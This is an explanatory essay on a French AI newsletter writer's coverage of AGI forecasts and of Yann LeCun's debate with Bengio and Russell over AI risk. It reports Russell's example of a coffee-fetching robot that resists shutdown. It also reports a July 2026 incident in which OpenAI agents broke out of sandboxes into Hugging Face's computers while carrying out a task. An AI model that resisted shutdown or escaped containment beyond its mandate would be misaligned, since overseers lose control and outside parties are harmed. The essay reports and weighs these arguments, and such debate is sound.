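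Zuckerberg made a similar point in Jestin's May 2025 newsletter, where he said that Meta had enough ideas but too few ways to test them. If experiments are the bottleneck, a million brilliant AIs will mostly be waiting for results. Amodei's essay allows for slow experiments, which is partly why he predicts a tenfold speed-up rather than a thousandfold one. Still, Brette's objection seems harder to answer, because better training might produce an AI that asks original questions, but it won't shorten a five-year clinical trial to six months.

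### Small savings and a possible bubble

Jestin often covers news that AI is having less effect than its promoters promise. In May 2025 he reported on a Danish study of 25,000 workers in 7,000 workplaces, in which users of AI chatbots saved an average of 2.8% of their working time, or about an hour a week. The chatbots also created new tasks for 8.4% of workers, including some who didn't use them. Teachers, for instance, had to check whether pupils had used ChatGPT for their homework.

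In *Sora 2 vs Veo 3.1; Why humanoids will fail*, from about 1 November 2025, Jestin presented conflicting evidence about AI's effect on jobs. He cited a Yale study that found no serious disruption of the American job market and a report on "workslop", AI-generated work so poor that fixing it takes longer than doing it properly. He also cited a Figaro article that partly blamed AI for a slowdown in hiring, and Walmart's plan to keep growing for three years without adding staff. He responded to the contradiction with a thinking-face emoji and did not try to resolve it.

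Three weeks later he wondered why AI research wasn't fully automated yet, and offered a Reddit comment as a partial explanation. The commenter used AI daily but hid the time it saved, because his boss would have given him more work. When he finished a document in five minutes instead of two days, a colleague still took five days to review it. The comment is about ordinary office work, so it doesn't explain much about AI research, but it suggests how a capable tool could produce savings as small as Denmark's.

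By early December 2025, Microsoft had cut some sales quotas for AI agents by up to half because customers weren't buying enough of them. Jestin had just advertised a special edition for paying subscribers on whether there was an AI bubble and whether it would burst, which he also covered in a podcast episode. He gave free readers many of the figures. Technology companies would spend nearly $3 trillion on AI through 2028 but generate only enough cash to cover half of it. According to JPMorgan Chase, they would need about $650 billion a year in AI revenue to make the investment worthwhile, and they had about $50 billion.

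That is a thirteenfold gap, but generative AI revenue had grown by about 230% in 2025, according to the same issue. At that rate, it would pass $650 billion in a little over two years, though few industries keep up such growth.

A crash wouldn't show that AGI is far off, just as the crash of 2000 didn't show that the internet was useless. Interest rates are better evidence about when AGI will arrive. In March 2025 Jestin relayed an argument that investors weren't betting on AGI, since 30-year American government bonds paid only about 1.6% after inflation. People who expect to be far richer soon have less reason to save, and companies that expect explosive growth want to borrow, so both should push rates up. People who expect AI to kill them also have little reason to save. The low rate suggests that investors expected neither outcome, though they may not have thought about it.

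### The forecasts in late 2026

METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, uses a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the horizon on its largely software tasks was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

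Twenty-seven hours is more than three working days, so in software AI is close to OpenAI's level 3. The two measures are only roughly comparable, because METR counts the time a human would take and OpenAI's definition counts the time the AI works. A manager would also want better than even odds that a three-day job gets done. If the doubling continued, the horizon would reach a full working year of 2,000 hours around the autumn of 2028, well before the end of Altman's two thousand days. But most of METR's tasks have checkable answers, unlike much of an organisation's work.

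AI has progressed even faster in mathematics. In May 2025 Jestin reported that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, had cut a standard matrix calculation from 49 multiplications to 48, the first improvement in 56 years. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-made disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, as Gil Kalai reported in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*. Lean, a program that checks every logical step, verified the proof. The conjecture, one of the main open problems in optimisation, held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, appeared the same month.

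AI can now clearly solve important conjectures, as Hassabis forecast. But people posed both of these conjectures, so the results don't show that AI can come up with important ones itself, which was the other half of his forecast. Nor do they refute Wolf's main point, since he expected AI to produce superb proofs soon. His claim that language models hadn't generated any new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts is now much harder to defend. Brette can still say that mathematics is exactly where he would expect AI to succeed. The main test of the "compressed century" prediction will be progress in biology.

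### Jestin's own timeline

Jestin gives no date or probability of his own for AGI in the notes to the October 2024 episode or in the free issues from March 2023 and 2025 that contain these forecasts. In the notes to his June 2025 episode on existential risk, he gives only other people's odds. He may have given a number of his own aloud or to paying subscribers.

In March 2023 Jestin wrote that the world was entering a new era and "ce n'est que le début" ("it's only the beginning"). Two years later he saw no reason why China wouldn't very soon be able to send hundreds of thousands of self-piloting drones against Taiwan. He is more cautious about robots in the home. When the company 1X put a humanoid on sale for $20,000 in autumn 2025, he wrote that he was "très sceptique" ("very sceptical"). He had given a reason in March 2025, when he wrote under a video of a robot doing kung fu that understanding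 the real world is different from generating the next word, "comme le dit Yann LeCun" ("as Yann LeCun says").

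## Yann LeCun's objections and the French debate on AI risk

Yann LeCun, whom Jestin quoted on robots, is France's best-known AI scientist and the most prominent researcher in the world to reject the fear that AI could cause human extinction. He grew up near Paris, developed a type of neural network in the late 1980s that still helps phones and medical scanners interpret images, and spent twelve years at Meta. In April 2023 Jestin noted that ten of the fourteen researchers behind LLaMA, Meta's language model, were French and worked in the Paris laboratory LeCun had opened. Two of the fourteen later co-founded Mistral, France's leading AI company.

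LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, is also in Paris. He got a "hometown-hero welcome" when he spoke at the city's VivaTech fair in 2026, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. Sciences Po, the university where much of the French political class studied, has hosted him for one of its "Grandes Conférences". AgoraVox's *Yann Le Cun* (2026) presented the event that September. So French people who hear an American executive warn of extinction can also hear a famous compatriot dismiss the idea. Yoshua Bengio, who was also born in Paris, makes the opposite case in French, but he built his career in Montreal.

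LeCun makes several separate claims, and it's possible to accept some of them and still worry.

### Is AGI a bogus concept?

"Human intelligence is, on the contrary, quite specialized," LeCun said at a conference at École polytechnique, near Paris, as HEC Paris reported. He and three co-authors have since argued at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) that evolution made people good at what survival required, and that we feel general only because we can't see our blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, the greatest chess player of all time, who isn't good at chess compared with a computer.

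They also rely on the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no single learning method works best on every possible problem. They argue that no machine could therefore be good at everything, and that one good only at what people do wouldn't be general.

Demis Hassabis called LeCun "just plain incorrect" in December 2025, after LeCun called general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). Hassabis thinks LeCun confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argues that no brain can master every conceivable problem, but that a human brain could in principle learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains never have enough time, memory or data.

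In 2025, Bengio, the American safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and many others proposed a more modest definition of AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Goldfeder and colleagues reject this definition as inconsistent and too narrow. They may be right that "general" is a bad name for it, but a machine that met the definition would still change the world.

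Rejecting the term "AGI" doesn't refute the risk, because the arguments for catastrophe require only an AI that is better than people at certain things, such as planning, persuasion and breaking into computers. The goal LeCun and his co-authors propose in place of AGI, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", is AI that can learn to exceed humans at *any* task humans can do, plus useful tasks they can't. This is close to what most people mean by superintelligence. The chess example is hardly reassuring either. If the best human player is bad at chess by a machine's standards, the best human strategists and security experts may be bad at their jobs in the same sense.

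Specialisation could still make AI safer, because if the future consists of separate expert systems, perhaps none of them will have all the skills needed to take over. The paper's slogan is that the AI that folds our proteins shouldn't be the one that folds our laundry. But the paper also suggests combining specialists into larger systems, which could have the skills that each specialist lacks.

### Language models and world models

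LeCun grants that large language models are useful, and even superhuman at translation and some programming. But he told the VivaTech audience that "there is simply not a path to human-level intelligence" through them. In The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025), he said the industry's plan to add more synthetic data and hire thousands of people to teach the models is "just never going to work."

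One of his reasons is about data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the eyes send about two megabytes of information a second, which comes to roughly 10¹⁴ bytes. That is about as much as all the text in a large model's training data. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports a version of this argument from a Paris conference in July. An obvious objection is that children born blind grow up intelligent on far less data.

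Another reason is mathematical. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, the chance is 37% after 100 tokens and 0.004% after 1,000. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one, which isn't how recent models behave. By this formula, a model that succeeds half the time on a long programming task of 100,000 tokens would need an error rate of about seven in a million. More likely, models make plenty of mistakes and fix many of them.

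LeCun's deeper complaint is that language models can't predict the consequences of their actions, and so can't really plan, as he explained in French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun on what comes after LLMs*. He wants to give AI a world model, an internal representation of how its surroundings behave. His preferred design predicts a compact summary of what happens next in a video rather than every pixel, much as a person who knocks a glass off a table knows that it will break but not where each splinter will land. There is some evidence that this works. Meta used V-JEPA 2, a model of this type, to get robot arms in two laboratories to pick up and place objects without collecting any data from the robots there, according to a passage quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* (2025).

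AI's progress in 2026 has been awkward for LeCun's position, and he has adjusted it a little. In Seoul on 12 October, he said that today's AI only reproduces accumulated human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). Those are large exceptions, because AI researchers use software to build better AI. He could still be right about robots and laboratories.

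Bengio has mainly replied that nobody knows whether human-level AI is a few years or a few decades away, so governments should prepare for both.

Even if LeCun's claim is right, it concerns only which approach will lead to human-level AI, and he has no doubt that one will. In the France Inter radio interview that Jestin summarised in April 2023, he called it obvious that AI would eventually surpass human intelligence at every level. He has raised a reported $1 billion to build systems that understand the physical world, remember, reason and plan complex sequences of actions. If he succeeds, his main reason for thinking that AI is too limited to be dangerous will no longer apply.

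### Would a superhuman AI want power?

LeCun answers that intelligence and the desire to dominate are different things. In a 2019 essay with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, he argued that evolution gave humans and other social animals a drive for dominance because it helped them reproduce. Machines didn't evolve that way, so they will have such a drive only if somebody builds it in. The systems he plans would look for actions that achieve a goal without violating fixed safety constraints.

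Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied to LeCun that year with the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. If the robot can stop people from switching it off, doing so makes it more likely to deliver the coffee, so it could resist shutdown without any survival instinct or lust for power. LeCun answered that only very foolish engineers would build a robot with such a goal and no safeguards.

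Bengio worries about both foolish and malicious engineers. He argues that even if most developers build docile machines, one person with a powerful system and a bad goal might be enough to cause a catastrophe. In June 2023, he and LeCun, each with a partner, debated in Toronto whether AI research poses an existential threat. The share of the audience who agreed that it does fell from 67% before the debate to 64% afterwards, a narrow win for LeCun's side.

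The debate gained a real case in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that such incidents were "totally preventable". He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them.

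He may well be right about the sandboxes, but his explanation fits Russell's argument better than his own. Agents that break into another company's computers while doing what they were asked are behaving like the coffee robot. The incident also happened at one of the world's richest and most experienced laboratories, so it isn't safe to assume that developers will add obvious safeguards. Forlini notes that an OpenAI safety researcher had made the same complaint about poor cybersecurity that week, and called it a main reason AI might do "great harm to the world".

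The core disagreement is probably whether there will be time to learn from such failures. LeCun said in Seoul that AI evolves gradually and in many fields at once, so no all-powerful system will suddenly appear. He also said that, with proper standards, developing AI is safer than building a jet. Engineers made jets safe partly by studying crashes. The same method works for AI as long as no early failure is too big to recover from, but Yudkowsky thinks one will be.

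### The pause and Jestin's four camps

On France Inter, LeCun said that a pause in AI research made no sense. He accepted regulation where lives are clearly at stake, as with self-driving cars and medical diagnosis, but thought that more research was the best remedy for AI's problems. He compared AI to the printing press, and he still does. In 2026 he told VivaTech that anyone who would block language models because they seem dangerous was "a medieval obscurantist". In his view, these models spread knowledge without generating it. That view was easier to defend in 2023, and the exception he makes for mathematics now weakens the comparison, because a printing press cannot prove theorems. He also said that email brought spam and scams, and "we fixed those too". In November 2025, however, Jestin relayed a Reuters report that ads for scams had brought in 10% of the 2024 revenue of Meta, LeCun's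 employer at the time.

LeCun has a better argument about power. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* (March 2024), he called the concentration of power through proprietary AI "a much bigger danger than everything else". If AI assistants are going to supply most people's information, he doesn't want a handful of companies to control them all. He also accuses Anthropic of lobbying to make open-source AI illegal. Bengio fears concentrated power too, but he points out that a company can't recall a model after publishing it, and that anyone who downloads the model can remove its safeguards.

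Bengio signed the March 2023 pause letter. In the same issue as the France Inter summary, Jestin sorted the reactions to the letter into four positions, noting that this was a simplification.

| Position | Whom Jestin names |
|---|---|
| Signed the letter, or share its fears | Yoshua Bengio, who signed; Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis, who didn't |
| Refused because it neglects present harms such as bias, disinformation and loss of privacy | Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major, Margaret Mitchell |
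| Refused because developing AI will also solve its problems, and the benefits are already immense while the risks are not yet high enough | Nobody |
| Refused because a six-month pause is too weak | Eliezer Yudkowsky |

Oddly, Jestin names nobody who trusts further development, although LeCun takes this position a few paragraphs earlier, in a summary where Jestin refers readers to the map. He could also have named Andrew Ng, the founder of Google Brain, who joined LeCun that April in an online talk against the pause. Jestin describes OpenAI separately, as "assez ambivalent" (rather ambivalent), and quotes Sam Altman as "a bit scared". He doesn't mention Elon Musk, the most famous signatory, who was setting up his own AI company at the time.

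The bigger gap is that Jestin treats how dangerous AI is and whether a pause would help as a single question. His map has no place for someone who fears extinction but still opposes a pause, for example because less careful developers, or China, would use it to catch up. Jestin does quote one practical objection from Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-generation company Stability AI, who said nobody would start training anything bigger than GPT-4 for six to nine months anyway because the chips weren't ready. If that was true, the pause would have barely constrained the laboratories and would have achieved almost nothing.

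### How Jestin handles LeCun

Jestin's summary of the France Inter interview gives LeCun's reasons as well as his conclusions, without sarcasm. Jestin interrupts the summary once, to doubt LeCun's promise that new jobs will replace the old ones. He points out that 47 of the 50 most common American jobs in 2013, which together employed about half the workforce, had existed for at least 60 years, and he infers that new technology creates few of the jobs most people do.

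The figure is weaker evidence against LeCun than it looks, because it also shows that sixty years of computers and automation had not wiped out the most common jobs. It also depends on how finely one classifies jobs. The economist David Autor and his colleagues looked at detailed job titles and found that about 60% of Americans in 2018 worked in jobs that hadn't existed in 1940. Jestin's stronger point, that displaced workers often end up in worse jobs, doesn't depend on the figure.

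Between July and early December 2025, Jestin released an eight-minute episode called "Pourquoi Yann LeCun pense que l'Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) est un concept bidon" ("Why Yann LeCun thinks AGI is a bogus concept"). The title attributes the opinion to LeCun without indicating whether Jestin shares it. A listener could easily take the title to mean that LeCun thinks machines will never match people, but he said the opposite on France Inter.

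Jestin's news items on LeCun are mostly about his career. When LeCun announced his departure from Meta in November 2025, Jestin called it "not surprising". LeCun had long argued that language models wouldn't lead to AGI, and Mark Zuckerberg had made him report to Alexandr Wang, a 28-year-old new recruit. In early 2026 Jestin relayed someone else's account of the quarrel, in which LeCun calls Wang inexperienced, says that Meta manipulated the benchmark results of its Llama 4 model, and promises a "baby version" of his world models within a year. At VivaTech LeCun himself gave a less personal explanation, saying that Meta had pulled his laboratory into short-term projects and that there was talk of restricting what researchers could publish.

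Jestin mostly explains LeCun's views and seldom judges them. He agrees with LeCun about what language models lack and disagrees with him about jobs. He neither agrees nor disagrees with him about extinction, and the notes to Jestin's own episode on the subject don't mention LeCun.

Jestin was more willing to argue with French television. In spring 2023 he released an episode on "approximations et omissions" in the latest AI edition of *C dans l'air*, the daily debate programme on the public channel France 5. He played extracts and summarised each one before replying to it. The extracts were barely audible, so he apologised in the newsletter and told listeners to skip them. His announcement doesn't give the broadcast date, the guests' names or the errors he found, so it is unclear whether he was complaining that the programme neglected the risk of human extinction.

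### The wider French debate

French institutions have mostly been closer to LeCun than to Bengio. LeCun and Arthur Mensch of Mistral both sat on the government's AI commission. In its March 2024 report, the commission called for heavy investment and warned against too much pessimism or optimism. Critics objected that people with a stake in the industry held too many seats, and that the report gave too little attention to catastrophic risks.

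Anne Bouverot, who co-chaired the commission, then organised the Paris summit of February 2025 for President Macron. The first summit in the series, in Britain in 2023, had focused on safety. The French renamed theirs the AI Action Summit, and Macron used it to announce €109 billion of investment. Bengio had just led a report on AI safety for some thirty governments, but it got much less attention than the investment. Dario Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity.

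The worried side is smaller but growing. Pause IA, the French branch of an international campaign, wants governments to halt the development of the most powerful systems. In January 2026 Bengio gave an interview to HugoDécrypte, the journalist Hugo Travers's YouTube news channel, which has millions of mostly young viewers. That September, Euronews' *Un pari sur nos vies* (2026) brought a former Anthropic researcher's warning to French readers. When LeCun called Amodei "deluded" three weeks later, the technology site Developpez.com covered the quarrel in *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*. The article favoured LeCun, crediting him with "un optimisme d'ingénierie" (an engineer's optimism) and Amodei with "une approche de précaution alarmiste" (an alarmist form of caution).

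Jestin is closer to Bengio on extinction and to LeCun on robots. Unlike Pause IA, he doesn't ask his audience to support any policy. There is no sign that LeCun, Bengio, Pause IA or the commission's critics have cited or replied to him. Searches for his name lead to his own pages and podcast directories, but they wouldn't turn up a passing mention on air or behind a paywall.
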